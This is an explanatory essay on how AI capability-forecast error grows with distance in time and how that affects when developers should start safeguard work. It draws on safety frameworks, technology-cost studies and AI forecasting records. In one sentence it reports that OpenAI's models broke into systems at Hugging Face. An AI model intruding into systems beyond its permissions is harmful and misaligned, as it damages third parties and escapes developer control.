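# How AI Capability Forecast Error Grows with Time, and When to Begin Safeguard Work

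## What a safeguard planner has to decide

A safeguard planner has to decide when to start building the measures that keep a dangerous AI ability from causing harm, such as filters that refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, monitoring that catches misuse, and security that stops a thief from copying the model. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer who wants them working on the day a model first has the dangerous ability must begin before anyone knows when that day will be. To choose the start date, the developer must rely on a capability forecast, an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do and when. These forecasts have errors, which tend to be larger when the event is further off. A planner who sets the start date long in advance therefore has to allow for a large error, but waiting for a better forecast leaves less time to do the work.

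As a made-up example, suppose a safeguard needs 12 months of work and the central forecast puts the dangerous ability 36 months away, meaning it is equally likely to arrive before or after that date. A planner who starts in month 24 and finishes on schedule has about a 50% chance of finishing too late. Starting earlier lowers that chance, and the planner has to decide how much earlier to start.

### The terms on one timeline

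A *capability threshold* is a stated level of AI ability at which specified safeguards must be in place. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens (*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A threshold on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, would require much less forecasting, since a developer knows how much compute it is about to use. The Forum objects that compute is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less of it and some large models have only benign abilities. A threshold on risk itself, like aviation's limits on catastrophic failures per flight hour, would be the most direct, but nobody can yet estimate the risk from AI reliably. Most frameworks use capability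 thresholds, although a capability can't be measured until a model has it.

The *arrival date* is the date on which a model first reaches the threshold. Nobody knows it beforehand, and people can dispute it afterwards. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a practice of treating a model as over the threshold in such cases, even without direct evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research ability, but Anthropic (2026) added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A model can therefore have two arrival dates, the day its developer can no longer rule out that it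 has reached the threshold and the day someone shows that it has. The earlier date matters more to the planner if the developer's rules take effect then.

*Remaining time*, written *h*, is the time from today to the forecast arrival date, which is 36 months in the example. Forecasters also call it the forecast horizon. The evaluation group METR publishes a different measure called a "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures task length by how long the task takes a skilled human.

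*Lead time*, written *L*, is the time it takes to put a safeguard in place once work on it begins, here 12 months. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on early warnings for tipping events (abrupt shifts of a system into another state), instead uses "lead time" for the time between a warning and the event. That time has to cover both making a decision and carrying it out. Safeguards also require a decision before the work, so a company that takes two months to approve a 12-month project has to start discussing it at least two months before work is due to begin.

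*Margin* is the extra time the planner allows beyond the lead time, in case the threshold arrives sooner than forecast. With a margin of 6 months, again only for illustration, the example looks like this:

| Month | Event | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Today; the forecast is 36 months out | *h* = 36 |
| 18 | Work starts | 36 − 12 − 6 |
| 24 | Last start that meets the forecast date, with no margin | 36 − 12 |
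| 30 | Safeguard ready | 18 + 12 |
| 36 | Forecast arrival date | central forecast |

The *miss probability* is the chance that the threshold arrives before the safeguard is ready, which here means before month 30. The *latest safe start* is the last date on which work can begin while keeping the miss probability at or below the level the planner accepts. Month 18 is the latest safe start only if the miss probability for that start equals the accepted level. If it is 20% and the planner accepts 10%, work has to begin sooner, and how much sooner depends on the spread of the forecast's errors.

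Planners have to decide what miss probability to accept by weighing the harm of starting too late against the harm of starting too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that safety policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is much worse than building evaluation infrastructure too early. This reasoning supports accepting only a low miss probability.

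### An error in the score and an error in the date

Many forecasts predict the score that models will reach on a test by a given date. The planner needs to know when models will reach a given score, and an error in the predicted score does not translate directly into an error in the predicted date.

Suppose the best model now scores 28 on a test, the threshold is 100, and scores are rising 2 points a month. If that trend holds, the best model will reach 100 in month 36. Suppose it scores only 88 that month. The *level error*, the difference between forecast and actual capability on a given date, is 12 points. The *timing error*, the difference between the forecast and actual dates on which models reach a given capability, depends on how fast scores are rising. If progress stalled once and has since returned to 2 points a month, the last 12 points take 6 months. If progress was slower all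 along (60 points in 36 months, or about 1.7 a month) and continues at that pace, they take a little over 7 months, and the best model reaches the threshold in month 43.

If scores rise in a straight line, the error in timing is the error in score divided by the slope. A 12-point shortfall means a delay of three months if scores rise 4 points a month, and a year if they rise 1 point a month. When scores level off near a test's maximum, the slope approaches zero, and a small error in score can mean an error of years in timing. Lead times are measured in months, so a planner has to convert past forecast errors from points to months before using them.

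### Why safety frameworks create the problem

The thresholds come mostly from the developers' own published rules. Anthropic issued the first such framework in September 2023, pairing capability levels with the mitigations each would require, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. METR's comparison of 12 companies' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that most outline dangerous capability thresholds to compare with test results. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this structure "if-then", meaning that if a model reaches the level, heavier safeguards apply. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at "Critical"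 it requires safeguards during development too. Such a rule sets when safeguards must be ready, but not when work on them should start. In the example, a developer that starts work when its model crosses the threshold in month 36 finishes in month 48, so for a year it has a model past the threshold and no finished safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum warned in its brief that severe weapons and cyber risks "may take significant resources and lead-time to address in advance of deployment".

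During that year, the developer can hold the model back or stop work on it. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. If the developer keeps to its rule, starting safeguard work late can therefore lead to an expensive halt in development instead of an unprotected model.

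In August 2026, OpenAI was building safeguards for a threshold that one of its models might already have crossed. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives 7 August as the day the company determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, waiting for engineers to move them into environments that met a new security standard. The company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and had yet to start its largest planned run of that kind. OpenAI was also reacting to a separate incident in which its models had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, so the case is not a clean test of starting safeguard work late.

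Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" ahead of its critical capability levels to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The length of the warning therefore depends on the interval between assessments, which may be much shorter than the 12 months the safeguard work takes. Google may also wait until a model reaches the level to choose specific mitigations, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. Anthropic acknowledges similar uncertainty about future mitigations in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and it is hard to start work early on safeguards that have not been specified.

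In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that such warnings will be reliable. The gap between an early sign and the dangerous ability may be smaller than evaluators expected, so that the ability emerges before the next scheduled test, or the two may appear together, leaving no warning. They conclude that evaluations can show the latest point at which developers must act, and that waiting for that point may be dangerous. They do not establish how often these failures will happen. But Anthropic conceded in October 2024 that its techniques could not confidently predict how much buffer remained, though it judged the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale.

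If safeguards take 12 months to build and a test result would come too late to finish them in time, the planner has to use a forecast to decide when to start. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers at Google DeepMind can use forecasts of when a model will reach the relevant capability threshold to decide when to prepare mitigations. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires such forecasts from the companies that sign it. Their frameworks must describe the mitigations they would need at each tier of risk and estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model beyond the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to state its assumptions and uncertainties.

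### Fixing the date now, or deciding later

Two planners have the same 12-month job and the same 36-month forecast. The fixed-date planner chooses a start date today and keeps to it. The re-forecasting planner updates the forecast arrival date every three months as evidence comes in, and starts work only when the remaining time has shrunk to the lead time plus a margin.

The fixed-date planner has to size the margin by the errors of forecasts made 36 months out, while the re-forecasting planner can use the errors of forecasts made perhaps 15 or 18 months out. The claim to test is that the re-forecasting planner therefore needs a smaller margin but has a tighter schedule. Waiting reduces the margin only if error grows with distance, so that forecasts made 18 months out are more accurate than those made 36 months out.

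Suppose the fixed-date planner starts in month 18, with a 6-month margin, and the re-forecasting planner relies on a 3-month margin and expects to start in month 21. In month 21, the new forecast puts the capability's arrival in month 31. The safeguard takes 12 months to build, so the re-forecasting planner will finish in month 33, two months late if the new forecast is right. The fixed-date planner will finish in month 30, a month before the forecast arrival.

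The forecast arrival could as easily move later. If the month-18 forecast moves it to month 48, the fixed-date planner still starts on schedule and finishes a year and a half before anyone needs the safeguard, perhaps having designed it for models that will be out of date by then. The re-forecasting planner can delay the start until month 33.

How often the planner updates the forecast also matters. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after they place a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate. In the example, a company that updated its forecast only once a year would get new estimates in months 12 and 24, and would have no margin left by month 24.

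The example makes three simplifications that matter. It assumes the lead time is known, but the work could overrun and use up the margin just as an early arrival would. It also treats an early arrival as roughly as likely as an equally late one, but even with a straight-line trend, the errors are skewed. A steady pace that leaves the score 12 points low in month 36 makes the arrival about 7 months late, while one that leaves it 12 points high makes the arrival only about 5 months early. Finally, the example assumes that every calendar month brings the same amount of progress. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research, leaving very little calendar time to notice a problem and react.

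## Why forecast error grows with distance in time

Forecasts should improve as the arrival date gets closer, as the re-forecasting planner hopes, for three reasons. Over a longer period, more unforeseen events push progress ahead of or behind the trend. The forecaster can also only estimate how fast the trend is rising, and a small error in that estimate adds up over the months. Finally, the trend itself may change. These errors grow with distance in time at different speeds, so the gain from waiting depends on which of them is largest.

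### Surprises that add up

In the earlier example, the best model scores 28 on a test and scores rise 2 points a month. Now suppose the gain varies from month to month, with an average of 2 points and a standard deviation of 3. (The standard deviation measures spread; for bell-shaped errors, about two thirds of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the average.) The gain might be large in a month when a developer releases an unusually strong model, and zero in a month with no releases. Each month's surprise is the difference between its actual gain and the average. If surprises are permanent, so that the next month's progress starts from the new score, the forecast error after *h* months is the sum of *h* monthly surprises. Statisticians call such a series a random walk with drift, where the drift is the average monthly gain.

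Good and bad surprises partly cancel, so their sum grows more slowly than the number of months. When the surprises are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. If each month's surprise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the variance after *h* months is 9*h* and the standard deviation is 3√*h*. The standard deviation is therefore 9 points after 9 months and 18 points after 36, so it doubles when the forecast looks four times as far ahead.

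This part of the error grows with distance only if the surprises are permanent. If progress usually returns to the old trend line after a bad month, the surprises stop adding up, and this part of the error is about as large at one month as at 36. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) studied how the costs of technologies fall over time and modeled them as a random walk, in which surprises are permanent. On average, this gave more accurate forecasts than a fixed trend line with temporary noise, especially at short distances, though most of the records were too short for standard statistical tests to distinguish the two models. The random walk is at best an approximation for AI test scores. The best score to date can't fall, so the surprises look like months of no change broken by jumps. Those jumps also add up, so the error still grows with distance.

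### A slope estimated from a short history

The forecaster doesn't know that the true average gain is 2 points a month, so they estimate it from the average gain over the past *m* months. This is the latest score minus the score *m* months ago, divided by *m*. Luck in those months can make the estimate too high or too low. If the monthly surprises have a standard deviation of 3 points, the estimate has a standard deviation of 3/√*m*, or about 0.6 points a month for a 24-month history.

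Unlike the monthly surprises, an error in the slope never cancels out, because the slope is wrong by the same amount every month. A slope that is 0.6 points per month too high puts the forecast about 7 points too high after 12 months and about 22 points too high after 36. This part of the error grows in proportion to the distance in time.

Farmer and Lafond combined the two in one formula. Their forecast is the latest value plus the estimated slope times *h*, which makes the forecast error

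*h* × (true slope − estimated slope) + the sum of the next *h* surprises.

Past surprises determine the error in the slope, and future surprises make up the rest. If past and future surprises are independent, the variances of the two parts add. Write *K* for the standard deviation of one month's surprise. The estimated slope has variance *K*²/*m*, and multiplying the slope error by *h* multiplies its variance by *h*². The future surprises have variance *K*²*h*. So

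variance of the level error = *K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*).

The two parts of the error are equal when *h* equals *m*. With a 24-month history, surprises cause most of the error in forecasts less than 24 months ahead, and error in the estimated slope causes most of it beyond that. A longer history shrinks the slope error towards zero, but the surprises would remain even if the forecaster knew the slope exactly.

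*K* is also an estimate, which matters when the history is short. Measured against the estimated *K*, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 2 when *m* is 5 and about 1.1 when *m* is 24.

### A trend that changes

The formula assumes the true slope stays the same. Suppose instead that in month 12, when the score is 52, progress speeds up from 2 points a month to 4. The remaining 48 points then take 12 months instead of 24, so the best model reaches the threshold of 100 in month 24, a year earlier than forecast. After a single change like this, the level error grows in proportion to the time since the change.

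If the slope drifts a little every month, the error grows faster still, because each change in the slope affects every later month. When the changes are independent and about equal in size, the variance of the error grows roughly as *h*³, so doubling the distance *h* multiplies the error by about 2.8. Farmer and Lafond remark that a varying slope can easily make squared errors grow faster than *h*², but they do not model this effect.

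### The test on past technologies

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond forecast later costs from each past year in their records, using only the data up to that year, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They began with 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources, household goods and food, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. Each forecast used the five most recent yearly changes in the logarithm of cost. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 looked no more than 20 years ahead. To pool errors across technologies, they divided each error by the typical size of that technology's recent departures from its cost trend.

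Many of these forecasts overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 6,391 independent pieces of evidence. To account for this, the authors simulated cost histories that followed their model, ran the same forecasts on them, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

Squared errors grew with distance much as *h* + *h*²/*m* predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to correlated noise, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. In their corrected model, each year's surprise is a new shock plus a fraction of the previous year's shock. With a fraction of 0.63, the model fits the errors well at almost every distance up to 20 years.

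The correction is less certain than the shape of the curve. The authors chose a fraction of 0.63 because it matched the errors. When they estimated the fraction for each technology and averaged the results, they got 0.25, and a model with that value failed their test of the error distribution. They also say they can't tell whether the model is well specified. Part of the correlation may come from the data, since many of the yearly figures are averages over a year, and averaging a random walk makes its successive changes correlated.

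The test probably also overstates the forecasts' accuracy. Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 technologies using each one's whole record, including the years being forecast. This excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and crude oil. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which trends would last.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues later ran a similar test on 51 of the same 53 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). They forecast costs from cumulative production, assuming that each doubling of production cuts the cost by a constant fraction and that the forecaster knew future production. Even with that information, their forecasts were only slightly better than those from a simple trend over time, because production had mostly grown at a steady rate and knowing it added little to knowing the date. When production growth is perfectly steady,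 their error formula reduces to the one above.

They also tested the whole distribution of errors, which determines how often a forecast misses by a very large amount. After they scaled each error by its predicted size, the errors fitted the expected bell-like distribution about as well as simulated ones did. They used a correlation fraction of 0.19, again an average across technologies. Other methods of choosing the fraction gave about 0.4, but the result varied with the length of the history, which they took as a sign that the model was somewhat wrong. For long histories and distant forecasts, a fraction of 0.19 multiplies the variance by about 1.4 and raises the standard deviation by 17%, while a fraction of 0.63 multiplies the variance by 1.9 and raises the standard deviation by 38%.

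The two studies use nearly the same data, so one does not independently confirm the other. Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample is probably strongly biased, because it consists of examples that earlier authors chose to illustrate falling costs. Both studies measure cost, and neither shows that AI capabilities follow the same pattern.

### From an error in the score to an error in the date

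As before, dividing the level error by the slope converts it to months. The surprises alone give a level error of 18 points at 36 months, and at 2 points a month that is 9 months. Writing *b* for the slope, the standard deviation of the arrival date is

(*K*/*b*) × √*h*.

For a random walk with a known slope, division gives the right standard deviation, even though a jumpy series can touch the threshold early and then fall back. Mazzolo (2023), in *First-passage time of a Brownian motion*, gives the distribution of the time that a continuous random walk with drift takes to reach a fixed level. Its variance is (*K*/*b*)² × *h*, the square of the expression above. In *Calculation of the Inverse Gaussian Distribution Function*, the same distribution describes when a steadily wearing part will fail.

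The distribution has a longer tail on the late side. In the example, the threshold has about a 4% chance of arriving at least 18 months late, but only about a 0.3% chance of arriving at least 18 months early. A symmetric bell curve with the same 9-month standard deviation would put both chances at 2.3%. A planner who uses the bell curve will overstate the risk of a very early arrival, at least when surprises are the only source of error.

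When progress is fast, a given error in the predicted level means a smaller error in timing, but fast-moving technologies also tend to be noisier. Across their 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that yearly noise was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both measured on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of yearly noise to yearly improvement is therefore often not far from 1, for fast and slow technologies alike. For transistors, the rate of improvement was 0.50 a year and the noise was 0.24, so noise alone would give a timing error of about 10 months in a three-year forecast. The same calculation gives about 18 months for DRAM memory chips and 31 months for solar modules, whose costs fell much more slowly.

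### A worked error curve

Slope error converts to months in the same way. The curve also needs a floor, written *f*, for error that remains even when the threshold is very close, for example because developers test their models only every few months. If the floor is independent of the other errors, the squares add:

*s*(*h*)² = *f*² + (*K*/*b*)² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*).

In the running example, *K* is 3 points, *b* is 2 points a month and *m* is 24 months. The ratio *K*/*b* is then 1.5, which makes the surprises about as costly in time as those for transistors. Let the floor be 2 months. All figures in this table are in months:

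| Remaining time | Error from surprises | Error from the slope | Total error, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| 24 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 10.6 |
| 18 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.4 |

If a planner waits until the threshold is 18 months away instead of 36, the timing error falls from 14.4 months to 8.7, or by 40%. The reduction would be 29% if surprises were the only source of error and 50% if the slope were the only source. Waiting gains less nearer the threshold, where the floor makes up more of the error. From 6 months to 3, the remaining time halves but the error falls by only about a quarter.

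Correlated noise would increase the error at every forecast horizon. With the fraction of 0.19 from Lafond and colleagues, the error in a 36-month forecast is about 17 months, and with Farmer and Lafond's 0.63 it is about 20 months. These figures are not estimates for AI, because the inputs are invented and noise in monthly AI scores could be correlated quite differently from noise in yearly costs.

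The curve is also an approximation, because it ignores the skew in timing errors noted earlier. If the true slope is one standard deviation above the estimate, at 2.6 points a month, the best model reaches the threshold in month 28, which is 8 months early. If the slope is one standard deviation below, at 1.4, the model reaches it in month 52, which is 16 months late. The table gives 11 months for both errors. I expect the curve to be accurate enough for comparing start dates, but too rough for estimating a small probability of early arrival when the slope is very uncertain.

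### When error does not grow

Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, set out the conditions under which average squared error cannot fall as the forecast horizon lengthens. The forecaster must minimize expected squared error by predicting the average outcome given all the information available at the time. A forecaster in month 18 could always repeat the month 0 forecast of the same outcome, so the best forecast in month 18 must be at least as accurate on average. It is more accurate only if something relevant came to light in between. Otherwise the two errors are equal, so error does not have to grow with distance.

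This argument applies to successive forecasts of the same event. It extends to forecasts of different events only if the series is stable, with the same variance throughout. Patton and Timmermann illustrate this with the US economy, which became much less volatile around 1984. A 1982 forecast of growth in 1983 could easily have had a larger expected error than a 1982 forecast of growth in 1985, because the economy was calmer by then.

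The arrival of a threshold is a single event, so the argument holds, on average, for a planner who keeps re-forecasting it well. News in a particular month can still leave the planner less certain, for instance if researchers publish a new training method that might bring the threshold much closer.

In a mean-reverting series, which tends to return to a long-run average, forecast error grows at first and then levels off. Patton and Timmermann simulate such a series, modelled on quarterly US inflation, in which half of any deviation from the average remains in the next quarter. The squared error of the best forecast is 75% of the series' total variance one quarter ahead, 94% two quarters ahead and over 99% four quarters ahead. Forecasting from further ahead than that adds almost no error. If AI scores kept returning to a known trend line, their forecast error would follow the same pattern,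 so waiting would improve the forecast very little until the last few months before the forecast date.

Scores near a test's maximum are a different kind of exception, because the error in the predicted score can shrink with distance while the error in the predicted date does not. Suppose scores follow an S-shaped curve that rises 2.5 points a month at a score of 50 and only 0.1 points a month at 99. If scores rise along this curve 4 months later than forecast, the forecast misses by about 10 points where it predicts 50, but by less than 1 point where it predicts 99. A forecast for the distant future, when scores are close to 100, therefore looks very accurate even though its dates are still 4 months off.

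The rule that forecast error grows with distance in time can also fail when the forecaster is poor. Patton and Timmermann construct a series that depends weakly on its previous value and strongly on the one before that. A forecaster who uses only the latest available value has a squared error equal to 75% of the series' variance one step ahead, but only 28% two steps ahead. This forecaster would do better to reuse the forecast made a step earlier for the same date. Patton and Timmermann also caution that the rule need not hold in small samples when the forecaster has to estimate the model, as anyone forecasting AI from a short history does.

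They also tested real forecasts, which Federal Reserve staff made from 1981 to 2000 of US output growth and two measures of inflation, up to five quarters ahead. For all three series, their combined tests rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts made the best use of information. In one version of the sample, the squared errors for consumer price inflation significantly violated the rule that error should not fall as forecasts reach further ahead. That version took more of its short-range forecasts from the start of the period, when inflation was volatile, so the violation may be partly due to that volatility rather than to poor forecasting.

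### Why a stable past gives no warning of a break

The error curve's noise and slope are estimated from past data. If the trend held steady throughout that period, the data contain no example of a break and provide no basis for estimating how large one might be. A more complex formula fitted to the same data has the same problem.

A history without trend breaks is also weak evidence that breaks are rare. Suppose each month has a 2% chance of a break, or about one break every four years. The chance of seeing none in a 24-month history is 62%, and the chance of at least one in the next 36 months is 52%. A forecaster who fits a curve to 24 months without a break gets the same curve as a forecaster in a world where trends never break.

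The curve can be more misleading when past surprises were small. If the monthly surprises had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 3, the timing error at 36 months would be about 5 months. The speed-up described earlier, which brings the threshold forward by a year, would then be more than two standard deviations from the forecast, and the planner would treat it as a remote possibility.

A planner can partly allow for breaks in a trend by basing the margin on errors pooled from many other forecasts. The cost histories that Farmer and Lafond used contain several clear breaks, and although their model does not account for breaks, the errors they measured include the effects. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This allowance is adequate for AI only if AI trends break about as often and as sharply as the costs of chemicals and transistors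 did, which has to be checked against the record of AI forecasts.

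## How AI capability forecasts have fared at different distances

The record of AI forecasts is short, and most of them looked no more than a year ahead. The best test of whether error grows with distance would use predictions of the same quantity for several dates, all made at the same time, and a 2021 contest came close to that.

### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley asked forecasters to predict the best score that any AI system would have on each of four tests on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The two most relevant tests here are MATH, a set of competition maths problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

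The best MATH score when the forecasts were made was 6.9%. The forecasters' median predictions for June of each year from 2022 to 2025 were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%, and Steinhardt thought the 52% surprisingly bold. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports an actual score of 50.3% in June 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports 69.6% a year later. A similar question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, Matthew Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% for the period before 2025. A record score can't fall, so if both questions used the same rules, the June 2025 score was at least 94.8%.

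The forecasts were too low by 38 points at 10 months, 49 points at 22 months and at least 43 points at 46 months. The error stops growing at the longest distance because scores were limited by the test's maximum. Measuring the errors in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) stretches the scale near the maximum and removes most of that effect. The errors are then 1.9, 2.2 and at least 2.8, growing by about half while the distance more than quadruples. If the errors had come from independent monthly surprises, they would have doubled.

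Most of the error arose on one day in the first year. On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts resolved, a score of 50.3% was published for Google's Minerva model, up from a previous best of about 7%. Had the forecasts resolved a day earlier, they would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 too low. The same jump raised the score in every later year, so the three errors are closer to one observation than to three.

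The timing error is more useful to a safeguard planner. A straight line between the forecasts for 2024 and 2025 reaches 50.3% at about the start of June 2025, but models reached that score 35 months earlier. In August 2021, a planner whose threshold was 50% on MATH would have expected to have almost four years, but would have had only about 10 months. If the safeguard took 12 months to prepare, even starting on the day of the forecast would have been two months too late.

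Forecasts for the other tests missed by less. The forecast for MMLU in June 2022 was 57.1%, and the actual score was about 68%, which the forecasters had still considered very unlikely. Models improved somewhat faster than predicted on a video test and somewhat more slowly at recognising images altered to fool them.

Hypermind's interface limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, which may explain some of the surprise, though Steinhardt doubts it explains much. He had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to predict the 2026 MATH score using a tool without that limit. The group gave about a 75% chance that the 2026 score would be lower than the one models reached in 2022.

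### The same date, forecast again

In summer 2022 several groups made new forecasts for June 2023, about a year ahead. Steinhardt registered his own in July. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were unsurprising. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, with a median of 76.3% for MATH against the result of 69.6% (Metaculus, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*).

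The forecast for the same date went from 49 points too low to about 7 points too high. This supports the planner who re-forecasts, but most of the improvement came from one piece of news, the Minerva result. A forecaster who waited from August 2021 until May 2022, before that result, would have learned very little about MATH.

Forecasting over a shorter distance did not help everyone either. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range of Hypermind's new forecast, even though Steinhardt had publicly called its median too low. In a separate tournament run by Karger and colleagues, superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) first put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%. Many had not taken Minerva into account, and models passed 55% well before 2024 began. The tournament's AI experts gave a final median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Their 95th percentile was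 only just high enough, if scores up to the end of 2024 count.

### Forecasts about a year ahead

Forecasts for the end of 2025 did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the results a year later. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%. Of these tests, Cybench is the most relevant to safeguard planning because it comes closest to measuring a dangerous ability.

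Statistical extrapolation missed in the same places. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers users prefer, and then an S-shaped curve from Elo to the test score. They forecast that by January 2026 models using the best publicly known tools would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. Epoch AI's results were 81% and 82%, so the first forecast was 6 points too high and the second 16 points too low.

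Before making these predictions, Pimpale and colleagues had backtested six methods on 38 models and six tests, fitting each method to older models and checking it against newer ones. The typical error on the best models ranged from 8 points for the most accurate method to 20 for the least accurate. The two-step method used for the 2026 forecasts had an error of 9.5 points. They split the models into four groups by release date, so some of the forecasts reached only about two months ahead, and they concede that this gives little evidence about longer periods. The backtest is good evidence for choosing between methods but gives almost no evidence about how error grows with forecast distance.

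Their forecasts of dates show how much uncertainty the method itself implies. In February 2025 they expected the best models to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For Cybench the date was December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. The first interval is 23 months wide for a date 13 months away, and the second is 36 months wide for a date 22 months away. Both have a longer tail on the late side, as expected when the slope is uncertain. The width of the interval depends on more than distance. For RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering with scores from only eight models, the central date was also December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

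In a 2024 study of how well computing power predicts test scores, David Owen could predict average performance across a large collection of tasks, but not performance on individual tasks. A safeguard threshold is usually closer to an individual task, such as troubleshooting a virus culture, than to an average, so planners may not be able to forecast it.

### Forecasts of dangerous abilities and task lengths

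Planners can have little warning, as virology shows. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, asked biologists how high the risk would be if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. *AI and Biological Risk*, a post from the same year, reports that the biologists' median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused biological catastrophe rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in that case. The superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.38% to 0.7%.

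OpenAI's o3 model had by then scored 43.8% on the test, beating 94% of expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The post concluded that models had probably already matched a top team, so the remaining time for that threshold was zero, but cautioned that test scores do not translate directly into real-world ability. It gave a median date of late 2026 for the more dangerous step of helping experts develop new biological weapons, and noted that nobody has settled what "significant support" means.

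Forecasts of METR's time horizon are easier to score. *AI and Biological Risk* started from GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, assumed it would double every four months, and forecast 8 hours by about April 2026. On that trend, models would have reached 16 hours in August 2026. METR's chart had a model at about 16 hours in May, about three months earlier than forecast, and the forecast was less than a year old. The 16-hour figure is uncertain because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks at the 50% level, which left few tasks to measure it with.

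Two forecasts made in 2026 were too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions made in mid-January. By early March, its author had decided that the time-horizon forecast for the year was clearly too conservative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel report of June 2026, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's chart had shown 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 3.4 hours about two weeks after that date, while the forecast allowed nearly eight months.

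### A direct test of accuracy against distance

These studies are hard to compare because each used different tests and forecasters. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared accuracy at different distances within a single tournament. The funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions about AI, with distances from six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. Prieto gave each forecast a log score, which rewards putting high probability on what actually happened. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the question's whole range scores zero.

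He found no sign that forecasts made about two years ahead did worse than those made less than a year ahead. The average score was 0.7, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus, so at any distance the forecasters barely beat a forecast that spread probability evenly across the possible answers.

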